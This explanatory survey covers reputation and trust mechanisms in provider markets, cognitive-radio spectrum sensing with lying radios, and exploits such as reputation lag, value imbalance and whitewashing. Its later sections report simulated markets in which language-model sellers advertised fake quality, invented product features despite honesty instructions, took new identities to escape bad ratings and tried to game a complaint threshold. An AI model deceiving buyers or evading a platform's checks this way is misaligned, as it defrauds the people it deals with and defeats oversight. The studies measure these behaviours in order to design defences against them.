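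The 100 reliable providers in the simulated market could together handle 1,000 requests per step, exactly as many as the clients sent. The failures came from how the clients distributed those requests. If all 850 clients that were not exploring had picked the same provider in one step, it could have finished at most 30 of their requests before the deadline, and more than 96% would have failed.

When Yu and colleagues also let providers drop expired requests and inform the clients, the average score fell further, to 0.43. Providers no longer wasted time on work that nobody could use, but clients learned of the failures sooner, so their negative ratings arrived sooner and the cycles became shorter.

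Clients can crowd onto a few reputable providers. One remedy in the 2013 survey is to lower a provider's chance of selection when it has more requests than it can handle. Another, SWORD, uses a central broker to spread work among reputable providers. Yu and colleagues note that the broker doesn't scale well and that clients cannot easily see how it decides, so they proposed DRAFT, in which each provider decides which requests to accept to protect its own reputation. *A Reputation Management Approach for Resource Constrained Trustee Agents*, by Yu, Miao and colleagues, addresses the same problem. *Efficient Task Subdelegation for Crowdsourcing* (2015) describes this line of work as balancing the load among providers with similar reputations. The survey still called the problem open, even with SWORD and DRAFT available.

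Clients can reduce the crowding without a broker. With Thompson sampling, two clients with identical records will often draw different numbers and choose different providers, so orders spread out among providers with similar scores. A client can also keep separate scores for correctness and punctuality. A translator that does excellent work but delivers late on busy afternoons would then keep its high correctness score, and the exporter's program could send it the contract in the morning.

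## How do radios that share spectrum decide whose reports to believe?

Some radios also depend on reports from strangers, but these reports describe a radio band instead of a provider. Governments license most of the usable spectrum to particular users, such as television stations, and some of them leave their bands idle much of the time. A cognitive radio can sense which bands are in use and adjust its transmissions, so it could act as a *secondary user*, which transmits in a licensed band while the band is free and leaves when the licensed user returns.

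A single radio cannot reliably tell whether a band is free. If a building stands between it and a television tower, it may detect no signal, start transmitting and spoil the picture for nearby viewers who receive the channel well. Radios elsewhere may have a clearer path to the tower, so the radios pool their readings. Each radio sends its reading to a *fusion centre*, usually a base station, which decides for all of them. In a network without a base station, each radio collects its neighbours' readings and decides for itself.

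Pooling reports gives radios a reason to send false ones. A selfish radio that finds a free band can report "busy", wait for the others to go elsewhere and keep the band for itself. A malicious radio can report "free" during a broadcast so that the others transmit and interfere with the broadcast.

### How many liars can block a band?

Whose reports count depends on the fusion rule, which turns the reports into a decision. *Enhancing Attack Resilience in Cognitive Radio Networks* (Chen, 2008) describes simple rules that count the "busy" reports and compare the total with a threshold. Interfering with a licensed user is worse than wasting a free band, so designers usually prefer the most cautious threshold, where one "busy" report is enough. A single radio that falsely reports "busy" every time the band is free can then block it for everyone.

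With 25 radios, the thresholds compare as follows:

| "Busy" reports needed | Liars who can always block a free band | Liars who can always hide a broadcast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 25 |
| 5 | 5 | 21 |
| 13 (majority) | 13 | 13 |
| 25 (all) | 25 | 1 |

A higher threshold makes it harder to block the band but easier to hide a broadcast. The cautious rule also works badly when every radio is honest. If each of the 25 radios wrongly reports a free band as busy 10% of the time, at least one will do so 93% of the time.

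### Why half is the limit

More elaborate rules can do better than counting, but none can cope if half the radios always report the opposite of what they sense. Suppose an honest radio reports "busy" with probability P in a busy band and Q in a free one, for example 0.9 and 0.1. Its report is useful because these two rates differ. A liar with the same equipment reports "busy" with probability 1 − P in a busy band and 1 − Q in a free one. If a share α of the radios lie, the overall rates of "busy" reports are

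busy band: (1 − α)P + α(1 − P)

free band: (1 − α)Q + α(1 − Q)

Subtracting the second from the first gives the gap between them:

(1 − 2α)(P − Q)

| Share of liars | "Busy" reports in a busy band | "Busy" reports in a free band | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 10% | 80 points |
| 20% | 74% | 26% | 48 points |
| 40% | 58% | 42% | 16 points |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |

When half the radios send false reports, the reports look the same whether or not the licensed user is transmitting. Kailkhura, Han and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Bayesian Detection with Byzantine Data*, proved that the fusion centre can then do no better than guess from how often the band is usually busy. Engineers call participants that send false data "Byzantine". *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) also describes a 50% limit, at least for very large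 networks.

Pooling reports can lose most of its value well before that point. If 10 of 25 radios always lie, a majority vote is wrong about 9% of the time, hardly better than one honest radio deciding alone. Without liars, the vote would be wrong less than once in a million decisions.

If more than half the radios send false reports, inverting every reading is no longer their best strategy, because a fusion centre that knew about it could reverse the result. They do more damage by inverting just enough readings that half of all reports are inverted, which leaves the fusion centre unable to tell from the reports whether the channel is in use. When 70% of the radios send false reports, for example, each of them should invert about 71% of its readings.

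In the proof, the fusion centre knows what share of the radios lie but not which ones. If it kept records of their reports, it would find two groups that usually contradict each other. To work out which group is honest, it would need further evidence, such as readings from its own sensor or the fact that the station broadcasts for only a fifth of the day.

Better radio hardware is unlikely to remove the problem. In *Byzantine Attacks in RIS-Enhanced Cooperative Spectrum Sensing*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2025) studied mobile radios assisted by relays and by surfaces that electronically adjust how they reflect signals. They found the damage depended mainly on the share of radios sending false reports, not on changes in the radio channels. The attackers did not need to know how good each radio's reception was.

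### Filtering reports by trust

Qin, Yu, Leung, Shen and Miao proposed a trust-aware architecture in 2009. It applies the beta model to the secondary users, identifies those that misbehave and excludes their reports from the decision. They reported that it was robust and efficient in simulations.

Parvin, Han and colleagues (2010), in *Towards Trust Establishment for Spectrum Selection in Cognitive Radio Networks*, adopted the 2009 network layout, in which a trusted base station serves the secondary users. They give a formula for filtering and combining reports. If we write +1 for "free" and −1 for "busy", it is

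R = wS + (1 − w) × (Σ τᵢuᵢ / Σ τᵢ)

Here S is the base station's own reading, w is the weight on that reading, uᵢ is radio i's report, and τᵢ is that radio's trust score for the band. The sums include only radios whose score is above a fixed minimum. The secondary users may transmit if R is positive.

Suppose two radios with scores of 0.9 and 0.8 report "free", while three with scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2 report "busy". Under a simple majority vote, the radios would not use the band. A minimum score of 0.5 excludes the last two radios. Counting "free" as 1 and "busy" as −1, the weighted average of the remaining reports is 1.1/2.3, or 0.48. If the base station also senses a free band and its reading counts equally with that average (w = 0.5), the combined result R is 0.74 and the radios may transmit.

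Now suppose the station senses a busy band and w is 0.3. R is still positive, at 0.03, so the radios may transmit even though the station and a fairly trusted radio have both detected the licensed user. The formula treats interfering with the licensed user and leaving a free band unused as equally bad. Requiring R to be well above zero would protect the licensed user better. Parvin and colleagues also set w equal to the station's trust in the radio that wants the band, which has no obvious connection with how accurate the station's own reading is. They left simulations to future work.

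To compute a trust score, the station needs a record of which past reports were right. Bhattacharjee, Debroy and colleagues object in *Trust based Fusion over Noisy Channels through Anomaly Detection* that earlier schemes based on the beta model take the counts of successes and failures as given. In their method, each radio predicts what its neighbours should be sensing. It has the locations of the licensed transmitters and estimates its distance to a neighbour from the strength of the neighbour's signal. From this it calculates the highest and lowest power the neighbour could be receiving on each channel, and so predicts "busy", "free" or "undecided". It then counts how often the neighbour's reports match the predictions.

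The method also allows for honest errors. For example, if a sensor wrongly detects a signal on 5% of free channels and noise flips 10% of its reports in transit, a neighbour will receive "busy" reports for 14% of free channels. A radio should not lose trust for mismatches at that rate.

In simulations where liars falsified at least 80% of their channels, 95% of the radios still reached pooled results with an accuracy as high as 84%. But when liars falsified fewer than 40% of their channels, the network as a whole did better by keeping their reports. The formula for the gap helps explain this, since a radio that inverts a share q of its reports keeps a fraction 1 − 2q of their usual gap. One that lies 20% of the time is therefore still 60% as informative by this measure, which is a good reason to reduce the weight of doubtful radios gradually instead of excluding them at the first sign of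 lying.

### The weighted sequential test

*Robust Distributed Spectrum Sensing in Cognitive Radio Networks* (Chen, Park and Bian, 2008) takes the gradual approach with a reputation-weighted sequential test, which Chen's dissertation explains in detail. An ordinary sequential test collects reports one at a time and keeps a running ratio of their probability if the band is busy to their probability if it is free. If radios report "busy" 90% of the time in a busy band and 10% of the time in a free one, each "busy" report multiplies the ratio by 9 and each "free" report divides it by 9. The test stops when the ratio reaches an upper limit, which declares the band busy, or a lower limit, which declares it free. With limits of 1,000 and 1/1,000, it would stop when one answer was four reports ahead.

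The weighted version gives each radio a reputation r that starts at 0. After every decision, r rises by 1 if the radio's report agreed with the decision and falls by 1 if it did not. The radio's weight is

(r + g) / (highest reputation + g)

or zero if r is −g or lower. Chen set g to 5, so that an honest radio with a few early errors does not lose its influence immediately. The test raises each report's factor to the power of the radio's weight. If the highest reputation is 45, the weights work as follows:

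| Reputation | Weight | A "busy" report multiplies the ratio by |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 1 | 9 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 1.25 |
| −5 or lower | 0 | 1 (no effect) |

Chen simulated 500 radios moving around a 2 km by 2 km square, 3 km from a television tower that transmitted 20% of the time. The radios sensed the band every 30 seconds for two hours, which produced 120,000 decisions. Without false reports, every method was right more than 96% of the time, except for the rules that required one "busy" report or unanimity. When 100 radios always inverted their readings, the weighted test was still right 96.8% of the time, the best result of the eight methods. However, it needed 4.5 to 5.5 times as many readings, which takes more energy and time.

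The ordinary sequential test suffered most from these liars, probably because it collected several reports from some of them. Majority voting also did very well. The 96.8% accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because a radio that always assumed the band was free would have been right 80% of the time.

The same arithmetic favours a liar that always reports "free". It agrees with a correct decision 80% of the time, so its reputation rises by 0.6 per decision on average, compared with 0.8 for an honest radio that is right 90% of the time. After two hours it would have about three quarters of the honest radio's weight, although its reports contain no information. Chen found that the weighted and ordinary tests both withstood such liars. Chen attributes this to settings that guard against missing a broadcast, which means the reputations contributed little. Majority voting performed worst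 under this attack.

Better sensors can make the test easier to attack. Some sensing methods almost never mistake noise for a television signal. If the test treats a "busy" report as impossible in a free band, one such report makes the ratio infinite, and Chen notes that the test then gives the same answers as the rule that needs only one "busy" report. Allowing for lies in the calculation would be safer. For example, if the calculation assumes that at least 5% of reports in a free band are a false "busy", each "busy" report can multiply the ratio by at most 20.

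### Who turned out to be right?

Unlike the exporter's program, which may never get evidence of whether a translation was good, a radio can sometimes check a report that a band is free. When it transmits in the band, it may detect that the licensed user was there. But if liars get the network to treat a free band as busy, the lie goes undetected because no radio transmits there.

Chen's test compares each report with the network's decision, so the network doesn't have to wait to learn the truth. This works as long as most decisions are right. If liars sway several early decisions, honest radios lose reputation for disagreeing with the outcome, and later decisions become more likely to be wrong too.

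In *Secure Cooperative Spectrum Sensing in Cognitive Radio Networks Using Interference Signatures*, Choi and Shin (2013) have a trusted station, such as a cellular base station, transmit a test signal while the other radios are sensing. The network then knows the correct answer and can check the radios' reports against it. Liars could presumably still pass if they learned to recognise the test signal.

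A selfish radio can also deceive the others without sending false reports. It transmits an imitation or a recording of a television signal, which the honest radios then detect and report. Trust scores don't help here, because the honest radios are correctly reporting what they detect. Chen's defence checks where the signal comes from and how strong it is, since a television tower has a known position and typically transmits at hundreds of thousands of watts, while a handheld radio transmits at a few watts at most.

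### Honest radios in bad positions

An honest radio behind a building will often report "free" when the others report "busy", just as a liar might. In a network that covers a large area, an honest radio may also be the only one to report "busy". Under the IEEE 802.22 standard for regional wireless networks, one base station can serve an area with a radius of up to 100 km, so a single customer's radio may be the only one within range of a distant television tower. A filter that discards reports that differ greatly from the majority would remove the only report of the tower's signal.

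Chen suggests that a radio should lose more reputation for missing the signal if it is close to the tower, and none if it is outside the tower's range. But a liar could give a false position, so the network would have to verify positions independently. Min, Shin and Hu, in *Secure Cooperative Sensing in IEEE 802.22 WRANs Using Shadow Fading Correlation*, use the fact that obstacles tend to affect nearby sensors in similar ways. A radio's report that it hears nothing is plausible if its neighbours behind the same hill hear nothing either, but suspicious if they all receive a strong signal.

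### Liars who protect their scores

Liars can keep a good trust score by choosing when to lie. Feng's *Securing Cooperative Spectrum Sensing* describes attackers that falsify reports only about the few licensed users whose bands they want. Suppose a radio senses correctly 90% of the time and lies about one of 20 channels. It is still right 86% of the time overall, so its score is hardly lower than an honest radio's. A separate trust score for each channel would reveal that it is right only 10% of the time on the channel it wants.

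A radio can also report accurately until the network trusts it, and then start lying. In Chen's test, a radio that is right 90% of the time builds a reputation of about 192 in two hours. If it then inverts every reading while the network keeps deciding correctly, its weight takes about 40 minutes to halve and another 80 minutes to reach zero. Limiting how high a reputation can rise, or giving old reports less weight over time, would speed up this decline.

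*Security management based on trust determination in cognitive radio networks* (2014) warns of users that alternate between earning trust and abusing it. Its scheme cuts a radio's trust score after detecting an attack, and lets scores fade over time. New radios usually start at about half the maximum score, much as strangers do in the beta model.

Attackers can also coordinate their lies. Zhang and colleagues describe an earlier attack model in which one attacker decides how often each of the others should lie, based on how credible each one currently is. Such a group would be harder to detect than one whose members all lie at a fixed rate.

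### What deployed systems use

The evidence for these trust schemes comes from mathematics and simulation. The main American systems for sharing spectrum work differently. In 2010 the Federal Communications Commission, the US regulator, decided that devices using vacant television channels did not have to sense the band if they knew their location and checked a database of free channels. In the 3.5 GHz band, which commercial users share with Navy radar, databases assign frequencies, and sensors run by approved operators detect the radar. These systems therefore rely on the regulator to vet a few database and sensor operators, rather than on scoring thousands of strangers' radios.

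A database works well for television towers, which stay in one place. It is less suited to licensed users that move unannounced, such as wireless microphones, and pooled sensing might be more useful for detecting them. But Chen's test relies on the transmitter's position to calculate how likely each radio is to detect it, and Chen leaves mobile licensed users as an open problem.

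## How do providers exploit a good reputation?

A radio can report accurately until the network trusts it and then start lying, and a provider in a market can exploit its ratings in much the same way. Whether this pays depends on what a good name is worth. Suppose a translator earns an extra profit of v on every order because clients trust it, and could save g on one order by doing careless work. If the client notices and reports it, the translator keeps g but loses v on every later order. Later profits count for less than present ones, partly because the orders may never come. If each order counts δ times as much as the one before, with δ between 0 and 1, the translator loses

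δv + δ²v + δ³v + … = δv/(1 − δ)

Cheating is therefore unprofitable if g is below δv/(1 − δ). With v = 0.5 and δ = 0.9, the limit is 4.5, so a translator that could save 3 by using the cheapest model would lose more than it gained by doing so. If δ fell to 0.8, the limit would be 2 and cheating would be profitable. Dellarocas points out that public ratings give traders an incentive to be honest even in a one-time deal, because a bad report can change how everyone else treats them.

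The condition assumes that the client notices bad work, the rating appears before the next order, other clients act on it, and the loss is permanent. If clients recognise only three in ten bad translations, one careless job costs the translator 1.35 on average instead of 4.5, and cheating is profitable again.

### What is a good name worth?

In *The value of reputation on eBay*, Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006) used a field experiment to measure the extra profit from a good reputation. One of them, John Swanson, was an established eBay dealer in vintage postcards. He paired similar lots and randomly chose which lot in each pair to sell under his usual account, which had a net score above 2,000, and which to sell under one of seven new accounts. Across 198 pairs, buyers were willing to pay the established account 8.1% more, or about $1.20 on a typical $15 lot.

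The estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval from just below zero to nearly 19%. Some of the premium may have come from Swanson's earlier customers, who accounted for 24% of the bidding on the established account's lots and 11% on the others. But the same person packed, described and posted everything, so better service can't explain the difference, whereas it could have in earlier studies that compared different sellers.

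The $1.20 premium would deter any fraud worth less than about $119 if one fraud ended the premium for good and the dealer valued each sale at 99% of the one before. But one bad rating does not end the premium, since Swanson's established account already had one and still earned more. In a second experiment with 35 pairs of lots, new accounts with one or two bad ratings did about as well as new accounts with none. Resnick and colleagues suspect that most buyers looked only at the net score beside each lot, which a single bad rating hardly changes. They cite a later finding that bad ratings began to affect prices once eBay displayed them as a percentage.

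### Honest on small orders, dishonest on large ones

A seller makes 50 honest sales at $1 each, then takes $100 for something it never sends. Its beta score is 51/53, or 0.96, if every sale counts equally, but 51/152, or 0.34, if each sale is weighted by its value. In *Smart Cheaters Do Prosper*, Kerr and Cohen (2009) use the term "value imbalance" for the weakness that arises when a rating for a trivial order counts as much as one for a large order.

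Weighting ratings by order value makes the seller's score fall further after a large fraud, but it does not warn the victim, because the score just before the fraud is 51/52, or 0.98, with or without weighting. A client also has to check the size of the orders behind the score. If it kept a separate score for large orders, this seller's would be 0.5, the same as a stranger's.

### Alternating good and bad work

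A provider can also cheat, repair its score and cheat again. This is profitable if g is larger than the profit it loses during the repair. If the translator regains its reputation after six orders, it loses only 0.5 × (0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9⁶), or 2.1, instead of 4.5, so saving 3 on a careless job is worthwhile.

With a forgetting factor of 0.8, which helps a score recover faster, a translator that does one bad job after every six good ones has a score that swings between 0.68 and 0.81 indefinitely. A client with a threshold of 0.8 would accept it only after the sixth good job, when the bad one is due. The six good jobs would have to come from clients with lower thresholds.

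Salehi-Abari and White (2010) proved that a malicious agent can always find a cycle of good deals and cheating that lets it exploit FIRE, REGRET, Yu and Singh's model and probabilistic models forever. No single fixed cycle can do this to a model called AER, because the number of good deals needed to regain a given level of trust rises with each cycle. This probably also makes it harder and harder for an honest provider that makes occasional mistakes to regain trust.

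### Cheating before the ratings arrive

The exporter may hear about a bad translation only when the customer in Kraków writes back, and the translator can cheat other clients in the meantime. Kerr and Cohen call this reputation lag. If the translator can fill m orders before the first bad rating appears, it gains g on each of them and starts losing v only afterwards. Honesty then pays only if

g < δᵐv / (1 − δᵐ)

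With one order this is the earlier condition. As the delay grows, the limit falls quickly:

| Orders filled before the first bad rating appears | Largest saving that the threat deters (v = 0.5, δ = 0.9) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.50 |
| 5 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 0.27 |

A program that can serve hundreds of clients at once can exploit the delay before ratings arrive especially well. A market can limit the damage by capping how many unrated orders a provider may have at once.

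### Cheating before leaving

A provider about to leave the market has no later orders to lose, so its δ is zero and any gain from cheating is worth taking. If clients know which order will be the last, they should refuse it. The provider then has nothing to protect on the order before that, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier order, back to the first. An uncertain end date avoids this, but the provider usually knows its own plans better than its clients do.

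*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which negative feedback on eBay sellers rose by 44% before they left the site. The rise is consistent with sellers cheating deliberately before leaving, though some may have left because their ratings were getting worse. No change to the scoring formula can deter a provider that doesn't care about its future score. To deter such a provider, the market needs to hold something that the provider would lose on leaving, such as money.

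### Choosing the victims

Suppose a translator serves 95 regular customers well and cheats five clients who are unlikely to return. Its score is 96/102, or 0.94. The exporter's program is also a one-off client, so it would learn far more from a separate score for such clients, which is 1/7, or 0.14.

A provider can cheat some clients and keep its good reputation if it can tell its clients apart and the victims are few or their ratings carry little weight. Majority filters can make this easier by discarding complaints that are rare but true. EigenTrust can also make it easier, because it gives little or no weight to clients that only buy. An exporter choosing a provider could look instead for reports from clients of its own size and type, although there may be very few.

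### How the published models did against cheaters

Designers had usually tested their models against sellers that cheat at random. Kerr and Cohen programmed sellers to cheat deliberately and compared their profits with those of honest sellers. Their simulated market had 100 buyers and 250 sellers of each of three kinds: honest, cheating at random half the time, and using the exploit under test. Buyers paid in advance, a cheating seller sent nothing, and buyers found out after 14 days. All buyers reported honestly, which should have favoured the models. (The ART game was unsuitable for these tests, partly because every transaction in it has the same price.)

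The table gives the average cheating seller's profit over the last 500 of 1,000 days, as a percentage of an honest seller's. A figure above 100% means that cheating was more profitable.

| Model | Random cheating | Reputation lag | Value imbalance | Several exploits at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tran and Cohen (own experience only) | 122% | 139% | 146% | 6,765% |
| Beta model | 63% | 59% | 126% | 288% |
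| TRAVOS | 58% | 74% | 225% | 613% |
| Yu and Singh | 82% | 270% | 200% | 723% |
| Basic Trunits | 0% | 101% | 35% | 578% |

The sellers exploiting the lag were honest for 45 days, cheated for 15 and then opened new accounts. This strategy failed against the beta model and TRAVOS, apparently because buyers had already found reliable sellers and preferred them to newcomers. TRAVOS did worse than the simpler beta model against all the deliberate cheaters. It is cautious towards unproven raters, which wastes time when all raters are honest. A buyer using TRAVOS also stops asking others about a seller it already knows well, so it misses their warnings when the seller's behaviour changes.

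Basic Trunits, which Kerr and Cohen had designed themselves, held up best against value imbalance. A seller needs enough units of trust to cover the value of each sale. The market operator holds those units until the buyer reports, and the seller loses them if it cheated. A seller that has made 50 small sales may therefore have too few units to make the $100 sale. But newcomers receive some units to start with, so a seller can use them to cheat, then rejoin as a newcomer and receive more.

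For the last column, each cheat opened several accounts and used a different exploit on each. The cheat did not need to know which model the market used, because an account whose exploit failed attracted no buyers and cost nothing. These results depend heavily on free accounts, and whitewashing alone was more profitable than honesty under all five models. The market was also unusually hostile, since two thirds of the sellers were dishonest. However, Kerr and Cohen did not tune the cheats' settings, so a more careful attacker might have earned more.

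### Why reputations fade

A provider may lose its good name without planning any of these exploits. *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2003) studies a long-lived provider that serves a series of short-lived clients. The clients think it may be either a committed provider, which is always careful, or an ordinary one, which does whatever benefits it most. They see only a noisy signal of its effort. For example, a careful translator sometimes produces a bad file, and a careless one sometimes produces a good file.

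In one example, a provider earns 2 for careful work and 3 for careless work if the client trusts it, and 0 and 1 if the client does not. Either way, it earns 1 more in the current deal by being careless. The client should trust the provider only if careful work is more likely than not. At first, an ordinary provider benefits from the possibility that it is committed to careful work, and if it is patient enough, it can expect to earn close to 2 per deal on average.

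Cripps and colleagues proved that this advantage cannot last. If always being careful is not the provider's best choice in a single deal, clients will almost certainly learn in the end that the provider is an ordinary one. This happens because each new result changes the score less as the record grows. In the beta model, the score of a translator with seven good results in eight falls from 0.80 to 0.73 after one more bad file. With 950 good results in 1,000, it falls from 0.949 to 0.948. Since one careless job then barely lowers the score, the provider is tempted to do another, and over time clients can tell from the careless jobs what kind of provider it is.

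If clients could observe effort perfectly, a single careless job would reveal that the provider was not committed to careful work, and fear of being found out could keep it careful forever. The theorem does not imply that quality always collapses, because clients can still reward and punish a provider they know to be ordinary. But they no longer give it the extra trust that came from thinking it might be committed.

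Cripps and colleagues suggest that reputations can last if something keeps renewing clients' uncertainty about the provider, such as a chance that the provider's type changes. With software, this uncertainty persists because the owner can change the model at any time. Recent results therefore continue to matter to clients, and the provider always has a reason to keep performing well.

### Ratings and deposits in a market of language models

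Lei and colleagues simulated a market called TruthMarketTwin, in which language models play both sellers and buyers, to compare ratings alone with ratings plus a deposit. Sellers offer high- or low-quality goods at fixed prices and may advertise low quality as high. In the deposit version, a seller can back its claim with money, which it forfeits if a buyer successfully challenges the claim. Its profit on each sale is

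price for the advertised quality − cost of the actual quality − x × deposit

where x is 1 after a successful challenge and 0 otherwise. High quality costs $4 to make, sells for $8 and is worth $12 to the buyer. Low quality costs $2, sells for $3 and is worth $4. The deposit on a high-quality claim is $8, and a challenge costs the buyer $1.

| Sale | Seller's profit | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|
| High quality, honestly advertised | $4 | $4 |
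| Low quality, honestly advertised | $1 | $1 |
| Low quality sold as high, no challenge | $6 | −$4 |
| Low quality sold as high, deposit lost | −$2 | $3 |

If buyers challenge a fake with probability p, the seller earns an average of 6 − 8p dollars from it. This is less than the $4 the seller would earn by honestly providing high quality if p is above one quarter. The deposit's effect doesn't depend on future business, so it can also deter a seller in its last round.

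Ten sellers and ten buyers traded for ten rounds, and each version ran five times. All the agents used GPT-4o, a 2024 model. With deposits, fakes fell from 46 to 14 per run, or from 13% to 3% of sales. Sellers' total profit rose from $1,234 to $1,625, and buyers' total gain rose from $776 to $1,485.

This is weaker evidence against ratings than it seems, because the experiment in effect compared a deposit with ratings that had no financial consequences. The buyers had enough money to buy everything on offer, and they did, so a bad rating did not reduce a seller's sales. That made v zero, and a seller maximizing profit should have sold only fakes. The GPT-4o sellers were far more honest than that, perhaps because they were told in their instructions that a higher rating might attract more buyers.

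The sellers also seem never to have lost a deposit on a fake. They earned the full $6 on each of the 14 remaining fakes, and the buyers' total gain is exactly what it would be if no buyer had been compensated. Either the sellers put no deposit on their fakes or the buyers failed to claim. The sellers had no losses to learn from, so most of the improvement may have come from the written warning about the penalty.

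In separate interviews during the ratings-only runs, all the sellers said they would switch to low quality if the current round were the last. About 63% said they would take a new identity to escape bad ratings, and 16% said they would cheat while ratings were delayed. Each question offered cheating as one of two answers, so these figures may overstate how often the sellers would have thought of it unprompted. But the sellers did act on some of these ideas, taking new identities about 11 times per run.

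Deposits did not help in every condition. When the researchers posted a message about a price war, there were about ten fakes per run with ratings alone and eight with deposits, a difference well within the variation between runs. Like escrow, a deposit needs someone who can judge the work. That was easy in this market because the buyer learned the true quality after each purchase.

### Penalising complaints without knowing the truth

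CARP, a penalty rule by Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, does not require the platform to check quality. It uses only the share of buyers who complain, D, and the seller's current reputation, r, which runs from 0 to 1. In each round, the seller's reputation recovers a little and then falls by

c(1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ)

The constant c sets the overall severity. The allowance τ protects honest sellers from satisfied buyers who complain by mistake. If about 5% of satisfied buyers do this, the platform sets τ slightly higher, at 7.5%, and ignores complaints below that level.

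The term 1 + λr makes the penalty heavier for sellers with a better reputation. Yang and colleagues assume that buyers examine a trusted seller's claims less closely, so the same lie produces fewer complaints. They set λ at about 3.6, which makes the penalty 4.6 times as heavy for a seller with a perfect reputation as for one with none. If 17.5% of buyers complain, 10 points above the allowance, a seller with no reputation loses 0.10c and one with a perfect reputation loses 0.46c. In the beta model, by contrast, a long good record makes each new failure count for less.

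Yang and colleagues tested CARP in simulated markets of 30 sellers, using real product catalogues and four language models: Gemma-3-27B, Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash. The sellers wrote product listings and could invent features. Under competitive pressure, 63% to 80% of the features they added were false, even though they were instructed to be honest. Honest sellers kept all their sales under CARP, compared with 96% under a beta score, 91% under a flat penalty and 89% under CARP without the allowance. CARP also had the lowest combined harm to buyers and honest sellers of any rule tested, with all four models.

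The penalty alone hardly changed how much the sellers lied, but it protected buyers by reducing the liars' sales. The sellers became more honest only when the researchers also added a note to a seller's instructions after its reputation fell. In the note, the researchers blamed the fall on a recent change to the listing and told the seller to reverse it. When the note stayed in place for later rounds, the share of false claims fell by 57 and 62 percentage points for the two models that lied most, and by 17 and 34 points for the other two.

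Yang and colleagues interpret this as self-interest, because the note never mentions honesty and sellers that lost no reputation never received it. A neutral note given at the same moments had no effect. But the original note also contained an instruction, which the sellers may partly have been following. A real platform could not easily insert such a note into someone else's program. The deterrence condition assumes that a seller connects its losses with its own conduct, which these sellers mostly did not do without help.

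A seller that understood the rule could lie just often enough to keep complaints at the allowed level and never be penalized. Yang and colleagues calculate that such a seller would mislead about 2% of buyers, or about 9% if misled buyers complained only 30% of the time. When they told the four language models to try this, the models lied too often, misleading 24% to 35% of buyers, and lost their reputations. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, and a more capable seller might mislead fewer buyers but continue indefinitely without being penalized.

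## What can be done about fake and disposable identities?

A bad reputation hurts a provider only while the provider keeps the same name. A stranger scores 0.5 under the beta model, so a translator whose score has fallen to 0.38 can improve it by registering again. If new names are free, no penalty can hold a provider below a stranger's score for long. Using one name after another in this way is called whitewashing. Using many names at once, for example to pose as one's own satisfied clients, is called a Sybil attack. *Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Friedman, Resnick and Sami, 2007) treats these as separate threats, and a remedy for one does not always work against the other.

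### Why honest newcomers pay for cheap names

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) modelled the harm that free names do to a community. Members of a large group are paired at random in every round, and each member either cooperates or cheats. Two cooperators earn 1 each. A cheat earns 2 from a cooperator, who loses 1, and two cheats earn nothing. After each round, a share α of the members leaves and newcomers take their place. Everyone can look up the complete and accurate record of any name, so the reputation system's only weakness is that members can discard their names.

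With permanent names, full cooperation is stable when members cooperate with everyone except those who broke this rule in the previous round. A member who cheats gains 1 now and loses 2 in the next round, if still there. When one member in ten leaves each round, the expected loss is 1.8, so cheating leaves a member worse off on average.

If agents can change names freely, a cheat can avoid punishment by coming back as a newcomer. In theory, the group could deter everyone by threatening to stop cooperating forever after a single offence, but then one malicious member, or one person pressing the wrong key, would end cooperation for the whole group.

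A more robust convention makes newcomers "pay their dues". Newcomers cooperate in their first round, while veterans cheat them some of the time. Anyone who cheats and then changes names is treated as a newcomer again. If α is 0.1, veterans must cheat newcomers in about 58% of rounds to cancel the gain from cheating and changing names. This lowers a newcomer's average first-round earnings from 1 to about −0.05.

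Honest newcomers pay the same dues, although they have done nothing wrong. They get about half of the money back later, when they are veterans and cheat newcomers in turn. The average member's earnings per round fall from 1 to

1 − α/(2 − α)

which is 0.95 for α = 0.1 and 0.86 for α = 0.25. Friedman and Resnick proved that no other stable convention does noticeably better in a large group whose members occasionally make mistakes (for α below 0.3). An honest newcomer and a returning cheat look exactly alike, so anything that makes a new name unattractive to the cheat also hurts the newcomer.

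Newcomers pay dues in real markets too. For example, eBay buyers paid about 8% more for postcards from the established account. Friedman and Resnick's proof implies that dues do less harm if somebody receives them. A low introductory price benefits the client, whereas restricting newcomers to tiny jobs wastes most of what they could have produced. But small jobs also show a client whether a newcomer is competent, which the model leaves out because all its members are able to cooperate.

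A system that records only complaints can't make newcomers earn trust through good behaviour. Hoffman, Zage and Nita-Rotaru (2009), in *A Survey of Attack and Defense Techniques for Reputation Systems*, consider such systems especially vulnerable to whitewashing, because a blank record looks as good as years of honest work.

### Entry fees and one name per person

A system can charge an entry fee for each name. Veterans can then trust newcomers from the start, instead of making them prove themselves first, because a cheat who wants a new name has to pay again.

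The fee is hard to set. In Friedman and Resnick's example, rich members mind losing a given sum only a hundredth as much as poor members do. With α = 0.1, a member expects to earn about 10 during its stay. The fee would have to be about 111 to stop a rich member from cheating for a gain of 1, but a poor member would pay at most 10. Any fee low enough for poor members to join is therefore too low to stop rich members from cheating. Sharing the fees among members would return the money to an average member, but it would also encourage people to stay only for the payments, and those who leave early would still lose money.

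Software service providers differ in a similar way. A translation service that can serve a thousand clients before its first bad rating appears could earn back a fee that would ruin a small competitor.

Friedman and Resnick prefer a certificate that each person can get only once for a given market. It need not reveal who the person is. They explain the method, which uses a cryptographic technique called a blind signature, with an envelope and carbon paper:

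1. The applicant writes a new pseudonym on a sheet, seals it in an envelope with carbon paper, and signs the outside with their real name.
2. The issuer checks that this person has not applied before and signs the outside without opening the envelope. The carbon paper copies the issuer's signature onto the sheet.
3. The applicant opens the envelope and shows the signed sheet to other traders.

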